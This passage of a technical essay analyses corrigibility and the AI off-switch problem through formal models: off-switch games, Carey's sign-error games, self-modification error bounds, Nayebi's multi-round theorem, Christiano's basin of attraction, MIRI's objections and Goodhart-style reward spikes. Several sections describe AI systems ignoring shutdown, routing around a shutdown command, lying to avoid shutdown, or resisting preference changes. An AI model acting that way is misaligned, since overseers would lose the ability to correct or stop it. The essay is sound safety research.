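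Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard every loss of deference as a failure. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn from a list of the human's choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The human sends this list to the robot, and chooses somewhat randomly when two options are about equally good. They proved that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to such a human. They then ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that used three different approximations of the full range of uncertainty sometimes deferred, and made similar decisions to one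 another.

Deference therefore doesn't seem to require exact probability calculations in typical cases. Neth's worst-case argument is less encouraging, because if an agent has any chance of updating its beliefs incorrectly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. The simulations also drew the human's utility from the family of functions assumed in the robot's prior (its beliefs before seeing any data), so they don't test what happens when the prior is wrong.

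The data can also make people look less rational than they are. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone who must pick between two answers but finds them incomparable. The person may pick differently on different days, and the robot treats this as error. Current methods for training language models on human preferences usually force such choices.

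### Carey's sign-error games

Carey objected that uncertainty protects people only if the AI system's model is correct. In Carey's first game, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and the human advises the system. There is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the system's reward function, so that it counts the −50 as +54. The system doesn't consider this possible.

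| Reward function | True value of the risky action | Probability | System's choice | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 45% | Risky | 0.90 |
| Correct | −50 | 45% | Safe | 0.45 |
| Sign error | 2 | 5% | Risky | 0.10 |
| Sign error | −50 | 5% | Risky | −2.50 |

The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because it values that action at either 2 or 54. Even with the best possible advice, the average is −1.05. Letting the human suggest a shutdown partway through doesn't help, because the system's expected value is at least 2 for carrying on and 0 for shutting down.

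A hard-coded shutdown command, which the system obeys whatever its reward function, does help. The human can advise the safe action every time and order a shutdown if the system starts on the risky one. A correct system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

This protection fails if the system can reach the same payoff by a route on which nobody can give the command. The faulty system believes that people want the +54, so it expects them to order a shutdown only occasionally, by mistake. It takes the other route to avoid even that small risk, which brings back the loss of 50 and makes the average negative again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because correct systems then shut down too and nobody gains anything. Making the system indifferent to shutdown isn't reliable either, as Carey's other pair of games showed.

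The average loss in the first game is proportional to the chance of a sign error, so it is not itself a knife-edge result. The average becomes positive once that chance is below about 5.9%. But if a system has the error, no advice reduces the damage.

### Uncertainty inside the model and error in the model

The designers in Carey's games know that there is a 10% chance of a sign error, but the system assigns it zero probability. Suppose instead that the faulty system assigned a 10% probability to its +54 really being −50, and that people give the wrong order 1% of the time. A shutdown order would raise that 10% to about 92%. Carrying on would then be worth about −41 to the system, so it would shut down. It would do so for any initial probability above about 1.1%.

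Even if a system starts with a one-in-a-billion probability that the order is right, five independent orders would change its decision, as long as it still takes orders into account. If it starts at exactly zero, it treats every order as a human mistake, because evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

More data may not reveal the error either. One proposed safeguard has the system obey people for a trial period and then act independently only if its model has predicted their choices well. Carey describes a system that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. People always choose the good action, so the system's predictions look perfect and it passes the test. It then always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the system permanently ignores shutdown instructions.

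Carey concedes that the theorem about deference holds if the prior and reward function contain no errors, but people need a shutdown button for when something has gone wrong. Carey would therefore put the shutdown command in a small, simple module whose code people can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Verifying the module's code doesn't establish either condition, because both depend on the system's motives.

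### When the robot has private information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that deference can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

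| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of 1.75. The user knows this rule, so they can infer from a question that the code is modern. Always asking is worse by 0.75 on average, even though the assistant and the user have the same goal and the user is perfectly rational.

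Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can communicate all of it. Partial improvements in knowledge or communication can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the user the full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant stops asking about one kind of code. In another construction, the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it is allowed one additional message. These results prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

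Nayebi designed the separate deference term for this game. In the file example, a penalty above 1.5 for any move other than waiting would make waiting the best move every time, but would also lose the 0.75.

### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 post, Freedman and Gleave examine two more assumptions of the off-switch game, which are that it lasts one round and that asking is free. ("CIRL" stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game.)

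Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot has one action worth −1 and another worth 1. It proposes the bad one first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the proposal was bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to propose something better. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that nothing else it could do is worthwhile either.

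Any utility lost by asking is subtracted from Δ. With a mean of 1 and σ = 0.5, the robot stops asking once a question loses more than 0.0042. Benavoli and colleagues found that if sending messages loses any utility, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. Waiting can also lose utility because someone else may act first. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether several agents that would each defer alone still defer together. If two rival countries' systems each expect the other to act without consulting anyone, both may stop waiting for approval.

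Freedman and Gleave think some of these failures are mild. Their robots usually pause or ask about something else, and are unlikely to carry out the plan people rejected. They suggest studying degrees of corrigibility, since an assistant that asked permission before picking up every mug would be useless. The failure is worse when Rob is confident, because he books the hotel without asking anyone.

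### When the robot has nothing left to learn

If the robot's beliefs are accurate, losing its incentive to defer may not matter. At σ = 0.25 in the Gaussian example, the action has only about 3 chances in 100,000 of being harmful, and acting without asking lowers utility by 0.0000018 on average. The robot stops asking about an action only when it has good reason to expect approval. In an unfamiliar situation, its uncertainty rises and it starts asking again, even if the designers didn't foresee that situation.

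Russell defended this view against Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argues that a robot with a sufficiently broad prior should never become completely certain of something false. If the prior leaves out people's exact utility function but includes one that would get them 99.9% of the possible utility, they would still probably do far better with the robot than on their own. Russell also thinks it is easier for designers to specify how to learn values than to specify the values themselves, just as people can write an algorithm that finds the square root of a trillion-digit number, and prove that it works, even though nobody can guess the answer.

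Russell's 99.9% is a share of the possible utility, though, not a share of the situations in which the utility function is right.

Yudkowsky replies that the robot will stop exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if some uncertainty remains. From then on it maximizes the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, as if it had a single fixed goal. If that average is far from what people want, the robot has no reason to let them correct it. The post gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and would like to ask, but learning that the answer is red doesn't make it any safer.

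The incentive to defer can also disappear before the robot has learned anything. In the first hotel example, Δ was 8. If Rob can instead stay switched on and find out in some other way what the booking is worth to Alice, that option is worth 18, the same as deferring to her. The margin is then zero, although Rob is as uncertain as before. If Alice answers wrongly 1% of the time, the other option is better by 0.26. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it treats the human's decision as the only source of information.

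Russell answers that continuing to observe is also an action, and people might object to it because, for example, the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the robot should ask people about that too. This preserves the incentive only if people know something about the harm that the robot can't discover by itself.

The post's author concludes that the disagreement depends on whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Russell thinks this would require a prior that rules out the truth. Yudkowsky expects it to happen with any learning rule that people currently know how to write. He thinks a perfect rule would produce a system that people never needed to switch off, but if they left out one line, the system would not let them add it later.

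## How errors grow or shrink over time

When designers leave a small mistake in an AI system, the outcome depends partly on whether the mistake grows or shrinks as the system acts, changes itself and helps build its successors. In one line of theory, some errors can grow until nothing of value is left. But Paul Christiano has argued that a nearly corrigible system would help people remove its remaining flaws.

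### Agents that rewrite themselves

In a 2016 model by Everitt and colleagues, an agent chooses at every step both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. The second choice represents any way an agent might change itself, including indirect ways such as influencing its operator or exploiting its own bugs. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to change itself. It judges every possible new policy by its current utility function, so it never installs one that would do worse by that standard. The proof assumes that the agent foresees the effects of a change and that its rewards don't depend directly on which policy it has installed.

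Tětek and colleagues considered four ways an agent can fall slightly short of perfect rationality. For each, they found the largest possible loss, counting only rewards from step t onwards. The last column gives that loss for a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an error ε of 0.01, where the most an agent can earn is 100.

| Imperfection | What the error measures | Largest loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
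| Poor choices | Regret at the start, at most ε | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, 100 after about 916 steps |
| Wrong utility | Error in each step's reward, at most ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Wrong world model | Error in the probability of any set of next observations, at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| Wrong discount factor | The agent uses γ where γ* is correct | About (2γ*^h − 1)/(1 − γ*), where h = −1/log₂ γ | 42 if γ = 0.98 and γ* = 0.99 |

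(In the paper, the approximate formula for the discount factor lacks the minus sign in h. Without it, the loss would exceed the maximum.)

Only the first of these losses grows with time.

### Why a small regret permits a large loss later

If a poor choice at step t loses the agent δ, its expected utility at the start falls by only γ^(t−1)·δ, because the loss is discounted over t − 1 steps. The agent's regret at the start is at most ε, so γ^(t−1)·δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

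With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the permitted loss grows tenfold about every 229 steps. It reaches 1 after 458 steps, 10 after 687 and the full 100 after 916.

An agent can come very close to this limit. Suppose it earns 1 unit at each step for 917 steps, then switches to a policy that earns nothing from then on. Valued from the first step, the lost rewards are worth 0.99^917 × 100, or 0.0099 units, so the agent is 0.01-optimal. By step 918, it has lost everything it could still have earned.

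Better optimization delays this, but not by much. Making ε 10,000 times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.000001, only doubles the time, to about 1,830 steps. The discount factor matters more. With ε = 0.01, an agent can lose everything after about 66 steps if γ = 0.9, and after about 11,500 if γ = 0.999.

The guarantee is approximation-robust at any fixed step, because the permitted loss is proportional to ε. It is knife-edge as a guarantee for all time. An agent with zero regret never deteriorates (Everitt's result), but an agent with any regret above zero may lose everything after enough steps.

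The calculation doesn't require self-modification, because a fixed policy that works for 917 steps and then stops has the same regret at the start. Self-modification matters because it lets an agent replace the search that would normally keep its regret small. If an agent searches for a good plan at every step and always gets within ε of the best, its loss never exceeds ε, however long it runs. But if it can replace the search, a small regret at one step doesn't ensure that it will still be searching later. A guarantee for such an agent therefore has to limit its regret at every step.

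Whether the loss matters depends on why the designers discount future rewards. If people care 10,000 times less about what happens 916 steps from now, the agent has served them well. Tětek and colleagues think the more likely reason is that planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, the people around at step 918 will care about it as much as anyone cared about step 1.

### Errors that stay the same size

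An agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function or world model doesn't get worse over time. At each step it picks the successor that is best by its own standard, so its successors inherit the error without adding to it. If a perfect optimizer's utility is wrong by 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 of the possible 100, and this bound is the same at step 10,000 as at step 1.

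A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large, as the bound of 99.5 for a wrong world model shows. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, the agent earns 1 unit per step until something breaks, and nothing afterwards. One action never breaks anything, and another has a 2% chance of breaking something each time. The agent's world model gives both actions a 1% chance, so it is wrong by only one percentage point about each. The two actions look the same to the agent, so it may take the risky one every time and earn about a third of the possible 100.

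The general bound comes from a result that reinforcement-learning researchers call the simulation lemma, which limits how badly a world model can misjudge a fixed policy. If the model's probabilities are always within ε of the truth, the chance that events have departed from its predictions by step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. For ε = 0.01 this is 63% after 100 steps. The lemma assumes the worst about rewards after a departure. Adding up the discounted differences gives

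1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is about 50 in the example. The agent may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one by this much each, so it can lose twice as much.

The lemma has a simpler, slightly looser form, γε/(1 − γ)². The error in a policy's value shrinks in proportion to ε, so the guarantee is approximation-robust, but the constant is 9,900 for γ = 0.99. To reduce the agent's possible loss to 2, the same as for a wrong utility, the world model must be accurate to about one part in 10,000 after every possible history.

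Random errors do somewhat less harm than worst-case errors. Tětek and colleagues describe an environment in which each probability is equally likely to be too high or too low by ε. An agent with ε = 0.01 loses about 11 of the possible 100 on average.

An agent that uses γ = 0.98 instead of the correct 0.99 illustrates the bound for a wrong discount factor. It gives a reward half its weight after about 34 steps, so it values the next 34 steps as much as all the time after them. It may therefore choose to earn everything in those 34 steps and nothing later, when it could have done the reverse. Under the correct factor, the first 34 steps are worth 29 and the rest are worth 71, so the agent loses 42.

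Impatience also has an advantage, because it gives errors in a world model less time to accumulate. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the bound for the world model from 99.5 to 33. Adding the 42 for impatience brings the total to 75, which is still lower than 99.5. Tětek and colleagues note that designers can sometimes improve the overall guarantee by adjusting the discount factor, but the loss from poor choices then grows faster.

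### Nayebi's theorem for many rounds

Discounting causes similar trouble for a theorem about corrigibility. Nayebi extends the single-round guarantee, with its five weighted terms and three margins, to a game of T rounds, in which a refusal by the human shuts the assistant down for good. The theorem limits the probability of at least one failure (not waiting, lying or having an avoidable impact) in the whole game to

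(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where ε_ctrl is the assistant's regret at the start, ε_model is the largest error in any round's learned utility, and C depends on the margins.

The last factor arises for the same reason that a self-modifying agent's loss grows. The theorem measures regret at the start, so failures in later rounds add less to it, and the bound has to allow more of them.

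The theorem also needs each margin to be large compared with everything that might follow. Its proof replaces one unsafe choice with a safe one, which gains at least the margin in that round but may change all later rounds. The utility of each round lies between −B_max and B_max, where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, the α's are the weights and B is the limit on usefulness. The later rounds can therefore lose at most

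L = 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ),

and the theorem assumes that all three margins exceed L. This assumption is still present in the version published in February 2026. Together with the required order of the weights, it rules out all but the smallest discount factors:

1. The third margin, Δ₃, is never larger than the weight on caution, α₄. So α₄ must exceed L.

2. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ must all be larger than α₄, so they exceed L too. The four together exceed 4L, and so B_max exceeds 4L.

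3. Since L = 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ), this means that 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which requires γ to be below 1/9.

The first margin, Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, lowers the limit on γ further, because it exceeds L only if α₁ exceeds 2L. B_max then exceeds 5L, so γ must be below 1/11. An assistant with such a discount factor gives the next round less than a tenth of the weight of the present one. For the weights in the earlier example (16, 9, 8, 4 and 1), γ would have to be below 0.026.

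Nayebi's appendix gives a looser condition, which allows γ up to 1/3 in the best case. That figure comes from raising one weight at a time. But α₄ must stay below the three weights above it, so raising it to increase the third margin means raising those weights too, which also raises L. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping every reward to between −r and r doesn't help much, because correcting a choice then gains at most 2r, while the proof has to allow for a later loss of 2rγ/(1 − γ). That loss is at least as large as the gain once γ reaches 1/2.

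The theorem's condition on the margins requires a small γ, but the factor for the number of rounds is small only when γ is large. At γ = 0.99, which the theorem doesn't permit, the factor over ten rounds is about 10.5. For any γ below 1/11, it is more than 2.5 billion. In the summary post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi describes the failure probability as degrading linearly, not exponentially. The bound does grow linearly with the size of the error, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

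### Is the condition on the discount factor necessary?

A commenter on that post doubted that a strict order of priorities could work for an agent that looks far ahead. Nayebi replied that the safety terms each test a single step. For example, the assistant satisfies the deference term just by waiting, so it never has a reason to plan ahead for it. If that fully answered the objection, the condition on γ would be needed only for this proof, not for the result to hold.

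But the assistant earns its safety scores again in every round, so it may have a reason to stay switched on. With the example weights, it earns 16 + 8 = 24 units in each round that it waits and tells the truth. If these scores stop at shutdown and γ is 0.99, an assistant that expects to keep earning them values the later rounds at about 2,376 units. Lying loses it 16 units, plus at most 4 for the lie's impact. Making shutdown one percentage point less likely is worth about 24 units, so the assistant gains from any lie that reduces the chance of shutdown by at least that much.

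Designers could avoid this by giving safe behaviour a score of zero and departures from it a negative score, so that the assistant loses no safety reward when it shuts down. If the assistant can also still behave safely in every later round, whatever it has done before, then future rewards can differ only in usefulness, by at most 2Bα₅γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, B = 1 and a weight of 0.01 on usefulness, this is 1.98, less than the smallest margin of 3.98. An assistant that chose perfectly would then be safe even though it looks far ahead. For an imperfect assistant, the growth with the number of rounds would remain unless its designers could limit its regret in every round.

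Two further parts of the theorem provide little protection. The first concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. Given that no failure occurs, the chance that the meter ever exceeds λ over T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9, this bound is 96% over ten rounds and 99.6% over a hundred. The second part guarantees that the assistant does more good than immediate shutdown would, as long as the error is small enough. But the permitted error is positive only if the assistant's usefulness when it behaves safely is always greater than B, and B is the maximum possible usefulness, so no error is permitted.

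The theorem covers the assistant's successors by assuming that any agent it creates inherits the five terms exactly, which rules out copying errors. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can always determine whether an altered agent will ever misbehave, and suggests repeated checks over short periods instead. These checks would run the agent many times in simulation, but they can easily miss a rare failure. An agent that fails in one run out of 10,000 passes a test of 100 runs 99% of the time.

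### Christiano's basin of attraction

Neither theorem includes an agent that wants its mistakes corrected. Tětek and colleagues leave out any mechanism for human correction and see their results as a reason to study such mechanisms. Christiano (2017) argues in the post *Corrigibility* that a system close enough to corrigible will tend to become more corrigible.

Christiano argues that most agents building a successor would want it to share their own preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of what people want, its successors will keep the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent would instead want its successor to share the preferences of its overseer, the person it works for. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would like the approximation to improve. He therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction. A system that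 starts anywhere in the basin moves towards the bottom, so designers don't need to hit an exact target.

A margin only keeps a small error from changing the agent's choice, whereas in a basin the error itself shrinks.

Christiano describes an agent that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it be correctable. It shuts down because the overseer wants it to, and it doesn't need the balanced incentives that utility indifference requires. It also doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to stop. Christiano expects these predictions to improve as systems become more capable.

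The argument doesn't extend to an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves its long-term goals. If those goals differ slightly from the overseer's, the agent and the overseer become adversaries. Christiano thinks the same can happen with an agent that infers human values using a wrong model. Carey raised the same objection to the off-switch game.

Christiano calls the argument informal and concedes that some small changes to a system would still take it out of the basin. The argument also doesn't rule out a learned system behaving unpredictably in new situations, because its corrigibility is itself learned. Christiano suggests addressing that problem with adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system fail and train it on them.

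### What repair would require

A simple recursion makes the claim more precise. Let e(t) be the error of generation t, meaning how far the system departs from what its overseers want, and suppose that

e(t + 1) = k·e(t) + n,

where k is the share of the old error that survives into the next generation and n is the new error that each generation introduces. If k is below 1, the error settles at n/(1 − k). If k is 1, it grows by n each time, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. The table starts from an error of 0.1 and uses n = 0.01.

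| k | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 23 | No limit |

A basin of attraction requires k to be below 1. The guarantee is then approximation-robust in the new errors, since the long-run error is n/(1 − k), which shrinks in proportion to n. At k = 0.99, new errors of 0.01 per step would eventually add up to 1. The loss that a self-modifying agent's regret permits follows the same recursion, but with no new errors and with k = 1/γ, which is about 1.01 for γ = 0.99.

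The value of k depends partly on how many flaws are fixed in each generation and how much damage the remaining ones do. Suppose that people and the system together find half of its flaws in each generation and fix 80% of those. This removes 40% of the error, so k is 0.6. If the next generation is also more capable, so that each remaining flaw does twice as much damage, k is 1.2. Repair then has to offset the growth in capability as well as new mistakes.

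The value of k probably also depends on the kind of error. A system that misjudges how much detail its overseer wants in a report can notice this and ask. But if it is wrong about who the overseer is, or about whether the overseer wants to correct the system, the error affects the process that should repair it. Even if most errors shrink, one that grows by 10% per generation will eventually dominate, rising from 0.001 to 1 after 73 generations.

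A large enough error may also push the system out of the basin. Christiano accepts this and treats such failures as separate events that designers have to prevent. If each generation had a 1% chance of such a failure, the chance over 50 generations would be about 40%, however quickly the small errors shrank.

Max Harms's 2024 version of the idea, CAST ("Corrigibility as Singular Target"), would make corrigibility the system's only goal. This would remove one thing that could raise k, because a system with other goals has a reason to protect them from correction. It wouldn't help if training produced something that only resembled corrigibility, because the system's only goal would then be slightly wrong.

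### MIRI's objections

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects errors to persist or grow. Its argument, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible will resist being changed to want something else, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. A system whose goals are nearly right has the same reason to resist the last correction. In the recursion, this means that k is at least 1.

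Christiano would answer that this doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences include letting people correct it. MIRI doubts that training can reliably produce such an agent. It expects training to produce rough substitutes for corrigibility that look right during training but are slightly wrong, and that become badly wrong as the system gets smarter. MIRI also sees a conflict between corrigibility and general problem-solving, because developers train a system to get around obstacles, and their own safeguards are obstacles whenever they make a task harder.

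Part of MIRI's evidence comes from toy models of the shutdown button. Its researchers found no simple rule that avoids problems such as the agent's incentive to have the button pressed after bad luck, and MIRI takes this as a sign that real systems will be even harder. This inference is weaker for Christiano's agent because it doesn't depend on balancing two utilities.

The disagreement is largely about how greater capability affects k. Christiano expects a more capable system to predict better what its overseer would object to, which lowers k. MIRI expects it to find more ways in which its actual goal differs from the intended one, which raises k. Both effects could occur in the same system. An agent may predict perfectly that people would object to a plan and carry it out anyway, so better predictions lower k only if the agent's choices depend on them. The *From Barriers* post uses Geoffrey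 Irving's names for the two possibilities, "Adversaria" and "Basinland".

### Evidence about k

Neither side has measured k. Christiano offers an argument, and MIRI relies mostly on toy models and reasoning about goals. MIRI does cite one experiment on a real system, in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences in 2024. This shows that a trained model can act to preserve its current values, so k isn't automatically below 1, but it doesn't show how common such resistance is or whether it grows from one generation to the next.

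Formal work on corrigible agents supports preservation more than repair. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximizing agent and proves that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile environments. The agent in this model has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which is what designers want if the layer is correct. But if the layer contains a mistake, the agent may protect the mistake too, which corresponds to a k of about 1. The paper leaves open how the agent's safety would degrade after a successful attack on it.

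Nayebi's design could even discourage the repair of errors. One of the suggested side goals in its caution term is that the assistant's five terms and their weights stay unchanged, and the assistant loses utility if it gets a human to change them. This guards against manipulation. But suppose the assistant notices that it has learned the truthfulness term badly. If it reports this and people then correct the term, its caution score falls. To allow repair, the designers would have to distinguish changes people make after an honest report from changes the assistant manipulates them into making.

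The agents that Hudson trained on a transformed goal accepted nearly all updates. Acceptance is necessary for k to be below 1, but people still have to find the flaws and supply updates that fix them. Christiano's argument also depends on the system helping with both tasks.

Researchers could estimate k more directly by planting a known flaw in a model and letting that model help train its successor, for instance by choosing training examples or grading the successor's answers. Repeating this over several generations would show whether the flaw shrinks. They would need to compare successors of equal capability with more capable ones, since that is where Christiano and MIRI disagree. They would also need to plant different kinds of flaws, including some in the model's willingness to accept correction, because an average over many harmless flaws could give a k well below 1 even if the one flaw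 that mattered was growing.

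## Errors that are small on average but large where the agent goes

A learned objective can have a small average error and still contain a dangerous one. Developers measure average error, but most safety bounds need a uniform bound on the error. An agent that perfectly maximizes the learned objective loses little if the error is small everywhere, but it can lose everything if the error is small only on average.

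### The 2ε bound

Suppose the learned utility Û differs from the true utility U by at most ε on every outcome. The best policy is the one with the highest expected U, and the chosen policy is the one with the highest expected Û.

1. Expected utility is an average over outcomes, so switching between U and Û changes it by at most ε for any policy.

2. By step 1, the chosen policy's expected U is at least its expected Û minus ε.

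3. The chosen policy maximizes Û, so its expected Û is at least that of the best policy.

4. By step 1 again, the best policy's expected Û is at least its expected U minus ε.

The chosen policy therefore loses at most 2ε. No smaller bound is possible, because errors of ε in opposite directions can make a policy that is 2ε worse than the best one look equally good.

*PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, relies on step 1 and adds that an error does no harm if it is the same for every answer to a prompt. For example, a reward model that gives every answer 5 extra points still ranks the answers correctly.

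The proof uses the error for only two policies, the best one and the one the agent chooses. But the agent chooses a policy because Û scores it highly, so Û is more likely to overrate that policy, and its error on that policy is often larger than average.

### A thin spike

Suppose an agent can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and the true utility equals the setting. Two learned objectives each have an average error of 0.01 across the dial.

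- The first is off by 0.01 at every setting, so the agent loses at most 0.02.
- The second is exactly right from 0.016 upwards. Below 0.016 it climbs in a straight line as the dial turns towards 0, where it reaches 1.25. The agent sets the dial to 0 and loses everything.

Making the spike a thousand times thinner cuts the average error to 0.00001, but the agent still loses everything. A test of 10,000 random settings would miss the thinner spike 85% of the time. The guarantee is therefore approximation-robust with respect to uniform error but knife-edge with respect to average error.

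With more dials, even a wide spike can be hard to find. A region that spans a tenth of the range of each of 20 dials contains only one part in 10²⁰ of the possible settings.

### What counts as optimization

Cross and colleagues prove theorems about this kind of failure. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function g passes some test of similarity to the human value function f. They then deploy the agent to optimize the world. An optimizer takes g, a starting probability for every state of the world and an amount of optimizing power k, and returns new probabilities. It must meet four conditions:

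- With no power, the probabilities stay the same.
- The expected value of g never falls as power increases.
- As power grows without limit, the probability that g exceeds any level below its upper limit approaches 1.
- The expected value of g approaches its upper limit.

The last two conditions are equivalent when g is bounded, as it is in all the theorems. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·g) and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

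Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely states, with human values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The agent's values are identical, except that it gives the worst state a value of 1. The Boltzmann optimizer then has these effects:

| Optimizing power k | Expected value by the agent's measure | Expected value by the human measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
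| 50 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Up to a power of 20, people would see the agent making the world better by both measures. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true reward commonly follows this pattern, first rising and then falling, when an agent optimizes a proxy (a stand-in for the true reward).

Cross and colleagues call g η-catastrophic if, as power grows without limit, expected human value ends up at or below η under every optimizer and from every starting distribution that gives all states nonzero probability. If η is the lowest possible human value, they call g catastrophic. The definition is demanding, because a g that lowers value this far under only some optimizers doesn't count.

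### The three settings

In the finite setting, the value functions f and g each give every one of finitely many world states a number from 0 to 1. The test requires f and g to differ on at most a fraction β of the states.

If f is not constant and no state has a human value of 1, a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, because one wrong state is enough to cause a catastrophe. A railway junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, so ruling out a catastrophic g would require β to be below about one in a million, and then only a perfect copy of f would pass.

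The test can be looser if people regard some states as perfect and give them a value of 1. When f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic g can pass exactly when β is at least

(number of perfect states + 1)/(number of states).

With 100 perfect states among 10,000, the threshold is 1.01%. A catastrophic g must underrate all 100 perfect states and overrate a terrible one, because otherwise some optimizer could settle on a perfect state. This protection depends on ratings being capped at 1. If the agent could rate a terrible state at 1.1, one error would be enough again.

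The continuous setting describes the world by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. To pass, g must differ from f by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β, when the researchers draw states from some probability density. The theorem here has no exceptions. For every f, and every α and β between 0 and 1, a catastrophic g passes. The proof builds one:

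1. Clamp f so that it stays slightly away from 0 and 1. This changes it by at most α/2.

2. Choose a state where f is 0, and add a narrow spike there that rises to 1.

3. Add a narrow spike down to 0 somewhere else, so that g still covers the full range.

4. Make both spikes so narrow that the researchers' samples land in them with probability less than β.

The upward spike is now the only place where g reaches 1. A powerful optimizer puts nearly all the probability near that state, where f is close to 0 because f is continuous.

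In the third setting, human value depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them. The agent's value function must depend on the same attributes and also rise with each, but it may trade them off differently and need not be close to human value. Unlike the agents in an earlier model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which ignore an attribute entirely, this agent takes all of them into account.

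The theorem assumes that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. The frontier is the set of combinations from which no attribute can rise without another falling. An η-catastrophic g exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a human value of η or less.

In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about customer satisfaction and the number of meals. Suppose both attributes run from 0 to 1 and add up to at most 1. People value satisfaction twice as much as meals, so the best outcome is worth 2. An agent with these weights reversed serves as many meals as possible and leaves satisfaction at 0, for an outcome worth 1. No agent that passes this test can do worse in the limit, because every point on the frontier is worth at least 1. A total catastrophe requires an unusual set of possibilities, containing a point such that no other point is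 better in every attribute or worse in every attribute.

Small errors in the weights are less serious. If people weight satisfaction at 1.01 and meals at 1, and the agent swaps the two weights, it still ends up with no satisfied customers. But people lose only 0.01, which is within the 2ε bound.

### Existence and likelihood

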